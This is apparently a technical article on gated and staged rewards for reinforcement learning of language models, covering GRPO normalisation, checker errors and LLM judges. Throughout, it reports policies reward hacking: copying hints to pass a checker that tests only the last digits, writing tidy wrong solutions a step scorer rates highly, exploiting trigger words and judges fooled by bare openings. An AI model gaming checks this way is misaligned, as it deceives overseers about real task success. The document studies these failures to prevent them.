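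Lowering the weight of the length reward was a poor substitute for gating it. Reducing the ungated reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Under GRPO, this is partly because, when all the answers in a group are equally correct, only their length rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the weight.

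*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports much worse results with GDPO. Its developers tried four versions with up to five separate rewards, and none beat a single reward gated on correctness. They think separate normalisation diluted the correctness signal by giving every minor reward the same spread as correctness. The comparison is weak evidence against the method, since one run was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, but dilution is still a risk in a staged reward. If a developer normalised the judge's scores separately among the passing reports, scores of 0.80 and 0.82 would be stretched to −1 and 1 even in groups with failures. When all the reports are normalised together, the failures widen the spread, so noise in the judge's scores has less effect.

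### Ranking the candidates that pass

Jia and colleagues changed the judge's task instead of the formula. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images, with answers in groups of eight. A rule checked each final answer, and correct answers earned 1 point. The judge then compared all the correct answers in a group and ranked them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. Each answer's rank became a score between 0 and 1, and subtracting the average of these scores gave a bonus or deduction of at most 0.5. The judge ranked answers only if at least two were correct.

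The gate checked whether an answer was correct, and the ranking was meant to stop the policy from earning full reward for a correct answer that its reasoning did not support. In one such answer, the reasoning leads to −11 but the final answer is 10. The main measure counted an answer only if it was correct and followed from its reasoning. On this measure, the policy scored 47.4% after training on correctness alone, 52.3% with a judge that graded each answer separately, and 54.7% with the ranking.

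This method needs at most one judge call per group, and none when only one answer passes. Ranking also reduced the variance between repeated gradings from 0.026 to 0.016. If the judge ranks eight correct answers as tied, their advantages are zero, so trivial differences between them have no effect.

The deduction does not stop training from reinforcing weak answers when few answers pass. If two of eight answers are correct, the better one gets 1.5 points and the worse one 0.5. Under GRPO, their advantages are 2.5 and 0.5, the same as with judge scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The weak answer has a smaller advantage than the strong one, but it still scores well above the six that got nothing.

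### Partial credit when every candidate fails

None of these changes helps when no candidate passes, which often happens early in training on a hard task. Partial credit can help, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn even a tiny reward into a large advantage. If seven reports get 0 and the eighth gets 0.01 for a well-formed reference list, the eighth's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had been the only excellent report in the group.

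Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly this can end. Wang trained models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with 10 points for completing a task. The policy also predicted what it would observe next, and a rule gave it a small reward at each step when its prediction was more accurate than the one before. If λ is the weight of this reward and sᵢ is the amount that attempt i earned, then in a group where every attempt fails the advantage is

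Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − m) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − m) / σ

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the amounts earned. The weight λ cancels, so making the reward smaller does not make its influence smaller. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all had the same result. The policy learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising happened, its predictions became perfect, and it stopped completing tasks. The table gives success rates near the end of training for a model with 4 billion parameters.

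| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, without the division | 51.6% |
| The same, without groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| The same, with each reward normalised separately | 31.2% |

Most of these figures come from a single run, but the collapse occurred in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the ordinary division throughout training. Leaving out the division prevented the collapse. The prediction reward still didn't help, since a run with neither the reward nor the division reached 52.6%.

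Partial credit for parsing or compiling is probably less dangerous. Wang argues that a small reward does harm as long as it varies within groups and the policy can exploit it. Once every candidate in a group compiles, credit for compiling no longer varies and stops influencing the policy. Until then, groups in which only this credit varies train the policy only to compile. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tested a reward of that kind. The share of repairs that compiled rose quickly and then fell, while the share that were also correct stagnated or dropped slightly.

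Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, built a reward for writing fast programs with a separate level for each kind of failure.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the output | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
| Compiles but crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives the wrong result | 0.10 |
| Correct | at least 0.15, more if fast |

A program earns the speed reward only if it is correct, because the running time of a wrong program is irrelevant. No language model acts as a judge. Jing and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on groups of eight programs and tested it on 306 tasks. The share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. It reached only 39.5% when all failures got the same reward, which suggests that grading the failures added about 15 percentage points.

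Their other results make that figure doubtful. A reward for correctness alone also doesn't grade failures, yet it reached 50.0% correctness. Removing either of two small speed bonuses while keeping the graded failures cut correctness to about 40%, although only correct programs receive those bonuses. Jing and colleagues ran each version once, with the same random seed, and acknowledge that the comparison cannot show which parts are necessary. The full reward improved speed more clearly, since 46.4% of its solutions were correct and faster than the starting program, compared with 31.7% for correctness alone. Grading failures added little computing time, since the full run took 597 GPU-hours and the run without graded failures took 581.

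*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which also used a 32-billion-parameter model, tried partial credit for passing some of the tests and left out the division. The reward rose more smoothly during training, but the final policy did not solve more problems.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, offer weaker evidence in favour. Their reward for functionality gives a program 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it runs, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 depending on how many tests it passes. They included the level for printing because about a quarter of the failures they had studied printed nothing. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, which has no groups but also learns little when every reward is the same. On 20 test problems, the best version raised the share of programs that parsed from 45% to 60%, and one program passed at least one test. Two other versions trained with reinforcement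 learning wrote programs that parsed less often than those of the starting model. No run used a pass-or-fail reward, so the experiment cannot show that partial credit helped.

The reward also has two loopholes. A program that only prints a single character gets 0.6 for function. A security score makes up 40% of the total and does not depend on whether the program works, so code that doesn't parse still gets 0.4 if a scanner finds nothing dangerous in it. The reported average rewards are hard to reconcile with this design. The best version averaged 0.41, but its perfect security score alone was worth 0.40, and the programs that parsed should have added at least 0.07.

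### A second scorer for groups that all fail

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, keeps the ordinary correctness reward when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It calls a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, only when all the answers are wrong. Unlike the judge in the running example, this model scores only failed answers.

VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, so an early step gets credit for what it leads to. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation to get each step's advantage. Steps in the same answer can have different advantages, so training can reinforce a good beginning even if the answer goes wrong later.

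Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below come from their results for each benchmark.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on correctness | 24.8% |
| The same, without the division | 26.6% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| Step scores on every group | 21.7% |
| One combined step score per answer, on every group | 10.0% |
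| One combined step score per answer, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for restricting the scorer. When every group used the combined score, the policy learned to write long, tidy, wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly. Using the same score only in groups without a correct answer prevented most of the damage.

VeriGate's own advantage is less certain. It beat GRPO by 3 percentage points with the smaller model and by 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. The improvement of about 20% that Agrawal and colleagues report is an average of relative gains. Leaving out the division recovered more than half of the smaller model's gain without a second scorer.

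The method may also create a loophole that lets the policy gain by adding steps. If step scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with ten mediocre steps of 0.5 gives its first step a total of 5, while an answer with four good steps of 0.9 gives its first step only 3.6. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages do not change if every total in a group shifts or grows by the same amount, but the proof does not cover a change in the length of some answers.

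In the running example, a scorer for failures would cancel much of the gate's saving in judge calls. At a pass rate of 5%, the gate alone reduces the average number of judge calls per group from 8 to 0.4. If the judge also graded every report in the groups where none passed, the average would be 5.7. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain good steps worth reinforcing, but if all eight reports cite invented sources, the judge would pick out the best-written fabrication, and training would reinforce it.

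### Sampling again

A developer can also discard uninformative groups, those in which all the rewards are equal, and sample more prompts until the batch is full. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, popularized this approach under the name dynamic sampling. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the three algorithms as different ways of handling a group's standard deviation.

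Resampling adds no new reward for the policy to exploit, but it requires generating many more candidates, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. At a pass rate of 5%, about a third of groups contain a passing report, so the policy has to write three groups for each one it can use. At 1%, it has to write 13. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, draws 12 times as many prompts as it needs and generates 16 candidates for each. It scores them before the trainer processes them, so the trainer doesn't have to process the discarded groups. Resampling also tilts the batch toward prompts that the policy can already sometimes solve, and a prompt it never solves keeps using up samples without contributing.

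Some methods try to avoid generating the useless groups. GRESO, which *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes, predicts which groups will be useless from how consistent a prompt's rewards were in earlier passes through the data. *Selective Rollout*'s own method stops unpromising groups partway through generation. It is hard to tell which method is best, because earlier comparisons generally fixed the learning rate and the number of prompts per step, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found that changing either one can change how the methods rank.

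A staged reward needs a different filter from the one in DAPO. Before calling the judge, the developer can discard groups where no report passes, but should keep groups where all of them pass, since these give the fullest comparison of quality. Once a judge scores the reports, checking whether the rewards are exactly equal is also not enough. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) notes that graded rewards can leave a tiny variance in a group from which the model can learn nothing more. *ReToolSQL* keeps any group with a standard deviation of at least 0.000001, which works for its pass-or-fail reward. Eight reports with scores of 0.80 and 0.82 have a standard deviation of 0.01, far above that threshold, so a filter for judged reports must be based on how much the judge's scores vary when it grades the same report twice.

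## When the cheap check is wrong

The gates in the examples so far have made no mistakes, but real checks can fail a report that deserved to pass (a false rejection) or pass one that did not (a false acceptance). The arithmetic below applies to any gate, but nearly all the measurements come from correctness checks on mathematics and code, where researchers can compare the verdict with a known answer.

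A false rejection does more damage at a gate than in a weighted sum. Suppose a report that the judge would score 0.8 fails the lookup because it cites a real source missing from the catalogue. In a sum with weights of 0.8 for the judge and 0.2 for the lookup, the report's total falls from 0.84 to 0.64, which may still be the best in its group. Behind a gate, its reward falls from 0.8 to 0. The judge never scores it, so the training record contains no evidence that it was good. After a false acceptance, the judge still scores the report and can mark it down if the fault is one it can detect.

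### Both errors in the expected reward

Let v be the share of reports that deserve to pass, *a* the false rejection rate among them, and b the false acceptance rate among the rest. If the judge gives an average score of q to the good reports that pass and u to the bad ones that slip through, the expected reward is

E[R] = v(1 − a)q + (1 − v)bu

A good report receives an average reward of (1 − a)q and a bad one receives bu, so training favors good reports by the difference. If the judge detects the flaws in bad reports, u is small and false acceptances do little harm. If it misses them, as with an invented source that looks real, u is about equal to q and the difference is about q(1 − a − b). A better judge can lower u, but it cannot restore the fraction *a* of their reward that good reports lose to false rejections.

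The factor 1 − a − b also appears in work on training without a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers and explains that this factor scales the training signal when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. If the factor is zero, the policy learns nothing about correctness, and if it is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers.

False rejections accumulate from one check to the next. If the parser rejects 2% of good reports and the lookup rejects 10% of the rest, 11.8% of good reports never reach the judge. False rejections also accumulate within the lookup, because it rejects a whole report over one missing entry. If the catalogue lacks 3.5% of real books, the lookup rejects 30% of reports that cite ten real books.

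### How a good style dies out

Suppose the policy bases half its reports on journal articles, all of which are in the catalogue, and the other half on books. Every source is real. The judge would score the article-based reports 0.7 and the book-based ones 0.8, but the gate rejects 30% of the book-based reports, so their average reward is only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The table shows the results of a simple model of training. Each round multiplies a style's probability by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the two probabilities so they add up to 1.

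| Rounds of training | Book-based share, perfect gate | Book-based share, 30% falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 6% |
| 40 | 98% | 0.4% |

Training eliminates the better style, but would have favored it if the false rejection rate had been below 12.5%. With the weighted sum above, training would have favored it even at a rate of 30%, because its average would have been 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the article-based style.

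This would look like progress in the training logs, where the pass rate climbs from 85% to nearly 100%, as if the policy had learned to cite more carefully. Wrong rejections fall from 15% of reports to about 0.1%, because the policy has stopped writing the kind of report that the gate wrongly rejects. A developer who measures the gate's errors only at the end of training will therefore find almost none.

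If the same 15% of rejections were random, both styles would lose the same fraction of their reward, and the book-based style would still earn more (0.68 against 0.595). Gupta and Joshi distinguish such random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A policy can learn to avoid systematic errors by changing its responses, which is harmless if it only drops a stray full stop after its answer but harmful if it stops using books.

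Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark. With correct verdicts, it reached 75.9%. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the tolerance varies between models.

### How often rule-based checkers reject correct answers

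The best-known measurements date from 2025. Huang and colleagues found an average false rejection rate of 14% for mathematics, but rates varied widely. On Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems, the rate was 22%, and on general science questions one checker rejected 53% of the correct answers. The rates were also higher for stronger models, because they solve problems whose answers are harder for a rule to compare. Letting a small model recheck the rejections improved the trained policy by 3.6 points in science and 2.3 in mathematics.

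*TinyV* instead examined 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected, and counted an answer as correct only if two language models both judged it so. By that test, 38.5% were correct. This figure is not comparable with the 14%, because it is a share of the rejected answers and the 14% is a share of the correct ones. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

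During training on problems chosen for their difficulty, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all candidates. Early in training, it found no correct answer in 50% of groups, although only 35% had none. So in 15% of groups, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no credit. The rate of wrong rejections stayed high throughout training, so the policy did not learn to avoid them, perhaps because the wording of the reference answers caused many of them.

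In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection of a rewritten answer is an error.

| Checker | Rewritten answers accepted | Largest cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek's mathematics models | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
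| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unsimplified answers it could not parse |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows are the same software with different settings, and their results differed on 49.9% of the answers. With the default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. A developer could prevent most of these by cleaning up the text before comparing it. These error rates don't predict the rates in training, because a model does not produce each kind of rewriting equally often, and Xin did not train a policy.

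The cascade's failures need different treatment from the others. It crashed without giving a verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers and judged the rest correctly. Developers should mask answers that cause a crash, as Yang and colleagues did for iCoder, because a reward of zero would turn every crash into a false rejection.

Replacing the rule with a language model may introduce a different kind of error. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The factor 1 − a − b is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained with each kind of checker and finds that using a strong model as the checker matters most when the answers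 are hard to verify.

Tests of code tend to err in the opposite direction, because a wrong program can pass every test that someone thought to write. A program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. But 61.9% of the new tests written by language models rejected the correct reference repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who wrote it.

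### Ranking within the rule's verdict

HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, is a correctness gate that saves no judging, because a reward model also scores the answers that the rule rejects. The rule sorts the answers to a problem into two bands, and the reward model's score s sets each answer's place within its band:

R = −α + 2α × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) if the rule rejects the answer

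R = 1 − β + 2β × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) if the rule accepts the answer

Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the answers in the same band and group, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With α and β set to 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05.

HERO's developers chose this design because neither scorer was good enough alone. They collected 750 answers to the 250 hard-to-check problems from *TinyV*. Three rule-based checkers accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers. The reward model, with a lenient threshold, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

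They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check (MATH500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad) and two whose answers are hard to check (the 250 problems and a set of about 750 textbook questions). GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check answers. Before this training, the model averaged 48.2 on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

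| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Rule | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO beat the better of the other two rewards in every comparison, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. With a second model, of 8 billion parameters, it won by 2.0 to 5.6 points. After training on easy-to-check problems, a plain weighted sum of the rule and the reward model scored 61.4 on the 250 problems with the best of three weightings, compared with 73.2 for HERO.

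Training on hard-to-check problems with the rule alone left the policy slightly worse than before on the easy-to-check benchmarks. False rejections may explain the decline, but so may the inclusion of problems that were too difficult for the model. HERO's developers generated a solution to each problem and classed the problem as hard to check if the solution failed the rule, and some of those solutions must have been wrong.

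The developers also tested the effect of ranking answers that an ordinary gate would discard. They trained on easy-to-check problems and used the reward model to rank only the accepted answers, only the rejected ones, or both.

| Answers that the reward model ranks | Easy-to-check benchmarks | The 250 hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Accepted only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Rejected only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
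| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones, but a gate that saves judge calls ranks only the accepted ones. The reason is probably not that HERO raises the reward of many correct answers that the rule wrongly rejected, since the rule makes few mistakes on easy-to-check problems. Such answers also gain little in a mixed group, where the rule accepts some answers and rejects others. If the rule accepts four of eight answers and the scores are evenly spaced in each band, the best rejected answer has an advantage of −0.90 and the worst −1.10, so training discourages both.

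The effect is far stronger when the rule rejects all eight answers. The standard GRPO formula turns evenly spaced rewards from −0.05 to 0.05 into advantages from −1.53 to 1.53. The formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the width of the band cancels out, as the weight of the small prediction reward did in Wang's experiment. In groups where the rule alone would give no signal, HERO therefore adds a full-strength signal that comes only from the reward model, including any mistakes the reward model makes.

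HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The developers report that this weighting added 1.2 points on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 3.8 on the 250 problems. But the formula as written multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. The weighting can affect training only if they applied it to the advantages or left out the division.

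### When wrong answers pass

A false acceptance becomes dangerous when the policy can learn to produce it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this with a small task. The policy receives six digits and a table that maps each digit to a pair of digits, and it has to write out the resulting 12 digits. An answer is correct only if all 12 are right, but the checker compares only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits but an error in the first ten, so a policy can pass by copying the hint without solving the problem.

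They first fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct solutions, 30% copied the hint and 40% had a wrong last digit. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, on 320 responses in total. The table gives averages over five runs on new problems.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that the checker accepts | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct responses | 30.5% | 2.2% |
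| Wrong responses among those accepted | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The reward rose in all five runs while correctness collapsed. Copying the hint earned the same reward as solving the problem, and the policy moved toward copying, which was probably easier to do reliably.

Moya and colleagues work out when the share of wrong answers among accepted ones will grow. This depends on two effects. First, updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted wrong answers even more, because all of these probabilities depend on the same parameters. This effect can also work in the other direction. The second effect always favors the wrong answers, and it grows with their share of the accepted ones because a larger share contributes more to each update. In a simulation with a much simpler policy, correctness rose throughout when wrong answers began as 10% of the accepted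 ones, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

The result partly carries over to rule-based gates, because the experiment's checker is itself a rule that tests only part of the answer. But the conditions unusually favored cheating. The demonstrations had taught the policy to copy the hint, and the checker accepted 56% of its wrong responses at the start, whereas the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested almost never accepted a wrong answer. The experiment also had no judge after the checker. A judge that looked only at presentation would have made no difference, but one that compared all 12 digits would have given the copied hints a low score.

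A policy can also find such a loophole without demonstrations. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the response assigns the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule. One model did this on as many as 74% of the hard tasks.

A policy gains little from a false acceptance when the wrong answer is as hard to reach as the right one. The cascade that Xin tested accepts any answer within 0.01% of the correct one, so it passes 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Coming within one of a large number is usually as hard as getting it right.

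In an experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it also accepted wrong answers containing a trigger. With the word "python" as the trigger, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. With "Certainly" at the start of the answer as the trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy already used it.

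Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training record whether the accepted answers are right, because the rewards, probabilities and gradients look the same either way. The developer therefore needs some outside check of correctness. In their experiment, they checked a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, and used the results to steer the updates away from wrong answers. The policy then reached 95.2% correctness, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted response.

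### Which checks are safe to gate on

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Who Teaches Which Token?*, had to decide which of their checks were reliable enough to use as a gate. They train a small model to answer science questions, with help from four specialist models, and score its answers against a rubric. If an answer fails a criterion, a specialist may teach the model only if the specialist's own answer meets that criterion. The gate controls which specialists teach and does not set the reward, but a wrong verdict does the same kind of harm because it excludes a good teacher or admits a bad one.

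Programs check the criteria about numbers and formulas, and a language-model judge checks those about explanations and evidence. Xu and Zhang tested the judge on 578 pairs of a criterion and an answer, with a stronger model as referee and a third model to settle disagreements. On criteria that award points, the judge agreed with the final verdict 92.8% of the time. It gave no credit to any of 100 vague answers.

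On criteria that subtract points for a mistake, the cheap check wrongly reported the mistake in 39% of the answers that did not contain it. Xu and Zhang therefore kept these criteria out of the gate but left them in the reward with small weights, so that a wrong verdict lowers the reward by only a few points. Neither the gate nor the reward counts a criterion if its checker times out or gives no verdict.

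In one setup, the judge scores the content of an open-ended answer even if the final answer is not in the required box, so a formatting error does not prevent a good explanation from being judged. However, the final reward is multiplied by a format term that is 0 when the box is missing, so the answer still earns no reward.

A developer can also make a check safe to gate on by tightening it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports how often simple checks accepted wrong outputs as researchers added conditions to the checks.

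| Task | Loosest check | Wrong outputs accepted | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The first number in the output matches | 83% of 120 | 0 |
| Calls to software tools | The required fields are present | 87% of 500 | 0 |
| Code | The printed output matches | 55% of 100 | 0 |

For mathematics, the most useful single step was requiring a marker before the final answer, which cut the share of wrong answers that passed the check to 23%. For code, the share reached zero only with hidden tests. These rates don't count right outputs that a check rejects, and a stricter check is more likely to reject them. The tool-call check reached zero only when it required an exact match, which can reject correct calls if there is more than one valid form.

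In the running example, the parser is a reasonable gate if the prompt states the format and the parser ignores stray spaces and punctuation, because any good report can then pass. The lookup is safe with a fixed store of sources, as in *DR Tulu*. With an open catalogue, a missing entry is only weak evidence that a source is invented, so a small model should recheck failed lookups, as in the earlier example of the misspelled title.

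Before training, the developer can run the gate on reports already known to be good and count the rejections separately for each style, since an average rejection rate of 15% can hide a rate of 30% for book-based reports. Sampling rejected reports, as described earlier, can catch what this test missed, but only if it starts early. After 20 rounds in the example above, book-based reports make up only 6% of the output, and soon there are hardly any left to sample.

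## What the judge does not see, and what gets past it

When a gate rejects a candidate before the judge runs, nobody learns how the judge would have scored it. The judge may be rewarding a habit that leads to failures, but its records will contain only the candidates that passed the gate. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, think this caused one of their training runs to collapse.

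### The SMITH collapse

The SMITH system trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write small software tools and use them. Each tool consists of a Python function and a schema, a short description that gives the function's name and parameters. The model that uses the tool reads only the schema, so the tool is useless if the schema names a function that is not in the code.

In this run, the reward for writing a tool had three parts. A program awarded up to 1 point if the schema matched the code. Another copy of the model, the evaluator, then used the tool on test questions, and the tool earned up to 1 more point based on the share answered correctly. Finally, a separate language model with 30 billion parameters judged the tool's quality, for up to 0.5 points. If the schema did not match the code, the tool got 0 and the later stages did not run. This structural check takes little compute and saves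 judge calls, and part of it is unavoidable because nobody can test a tool that cannot be called.

The table shows the first seven steps. The fourth column, which is not in the paper, is the third divided by the share of tools that passed the check.

| Step | Tools that failed the check | Test score, all tools | Test score, passing tools | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
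| 2 | 10.4% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 23.9% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 28.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.40 |

At step 6, the policy began to write code with several plausible function names and a schema that named none of them. Other tools failed because their parameters did not match. The tools that passed were still almost as good as before, so failures at the check account for nearly all of the fall in the test score at that step. Tam and colleagues make this comparison only for steps 5 and 6. At step 7, the passing tools also became much worse, which failures at the check cannot explain.

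### Testing the explanation

Tam and colleagues blame the judge's preference for tools made of many small functions, which came from a prompt telling it to reward descriptive names and well-divided functions. Such tools had also done well on the test questions. Training reinforced the style until the schema's name no longer matched any function in the code. The judge could not give the resulting failures low scores because it never graded them.

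This could happen even though every failure scored 0. A gate affects the policy only through candidates that fail it, and at step 5 no tool failed because of a missing function. The judge could therefore push the policy toward the many-function style without the gate opposing it, until such failures began to occur.

The paper also gives a second explanation, that the judge gave mismatched tools partial credit, at half its usual score, and that this credit trained the policy to write them. This contradicts the first explanation, in which the judge never ran on those tools.

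The partial credit would also have been too small to reinforce a broken tool. The judge's part of the reward is at most 0.5, or 0.25 after halving. Under the paper's condition for reinforcement, the judge's score must be more than twice the group's average reward. With an average near 2, the score would have to exceed 4, but the maximum is 1. In a group of eight, a single passing tool with a typical reward of 2.1 rules out a positive advantage for any failed tool. Even if one failure got 0.25 and the other six got nothing, the average would be 0.29. Partial credit could have reinforced a broken tool only in groups where nearly every tool failed, and there can't have been many of those at step 5.

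After step 5, the developers also replaced the evaluator's weights with the policy's latest ones. Tam and colleagues consider this a minor factor, and the order of events supports them for step 6. The policy that wrote the tools at step 6 had learned only from the old evaluator's rewards, and the structural check runs before the evaluator. The new evaluator may have contributed to the decline at step 7. A fault in saving or loading the weights could also have disturbed the policy itself, and a check of the evaluator would not detect that.

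All of this comes from seven steps of one run. Nobody repeated the run without the judge or with a different judge prompt, so the many-function explanation is plausible but untested. The records also have gaps. The total reward at step 5 is higher than the maximum sum of its three parts, which is about 2.02.

Tam and colleagues draw five lessons, and the table compares each with what happened in the run.

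| Lesson | Would it have changed this run? |
|---|---|
| If the check gives 0 for a fault, the judge must also give 0 for it | No, if the judge never graded the failures |
| The judge's prompt should state every rule that the check enforces, with a scored example of a violation | Possibly, because it would change which passing tools score well |
| The judge's score should count only if the candidate passes the check | No, for the same reason as the first |
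| Developers should log each kind of failure separately | It would have helped them find the cause |
| Exact structural rules belong in the check, and developers should watch for styles that spread from successful outputs | The check already enforced the rule |

The first and third lessons are sound advice for a reward that adds a judge's score without a gate. The second matters most for a run like this one. The developers rewrote the judge's prompt and scoring code, and the final system trained for 60 steps. But they also changed other parts of the reward and don't report testing each change separately.

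### A judge that grades only what passes

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its grades with people's grades on a sample of outputs. If every output in the sample has passed the gate, the result holds only for outputs like those. In the running example, the judge might agree with human readers on 95% of passing reports and still give 0.9 to fluent reports full of invented sources. The test would miss this because the sample contained no such reports.

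The gate hides this weakness as long as it rejects all such reports. The weakness starts to matter when the gate wrongly accepts some of them, when the developer replaces the hard gate with a soft one, or when another project uses the same judge without a gate.

The same problem arises if the judge learns from a narrow range of outputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it when a policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write a phrase that announces a solution and then stop. The judge accepted these outputs even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

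They then compared two judges built from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One had learned from 160,000 graded answers, and the other from those answers plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer answers and labeled as wrong. On a set of general reasoning questions, the first judge accepted a completely blank answer 11.5% of the time and the second 0.1%. For one common opening phrase, the rates were 10.9% and 2.0%. Both judges agreed equally well with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, so the usual test of a judge would not have revealed this difference.

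A gate that requires a final answer would reject these outputs with almost no compute. But there would then be no record of the judge scoring them, so the developer would have little reason to look for the judge's weakness.

### Judging a random share of the failures

Judging a small random sample of the failures, as suggested earlier, shows how the judge scores them at little cost. Each failed report goes to the judge with a fixed probability ε. If the judge gives it a score of J, the report counts as J/ε, and if the judge does not grade it, it counts as 0. On average, the report counts as

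ε × J/ε + (1 − ε) × 0 = J

so the total over all failures is an unbiased estimate of what full judging would give. The price is variance, which for one report is

ε × (J/ε)² − J² = J² × (1 − ε)/ε

If ε is 5% and J is 0.6, the report counts as 12 one time in twenty and as 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 2.6, more than four times J.

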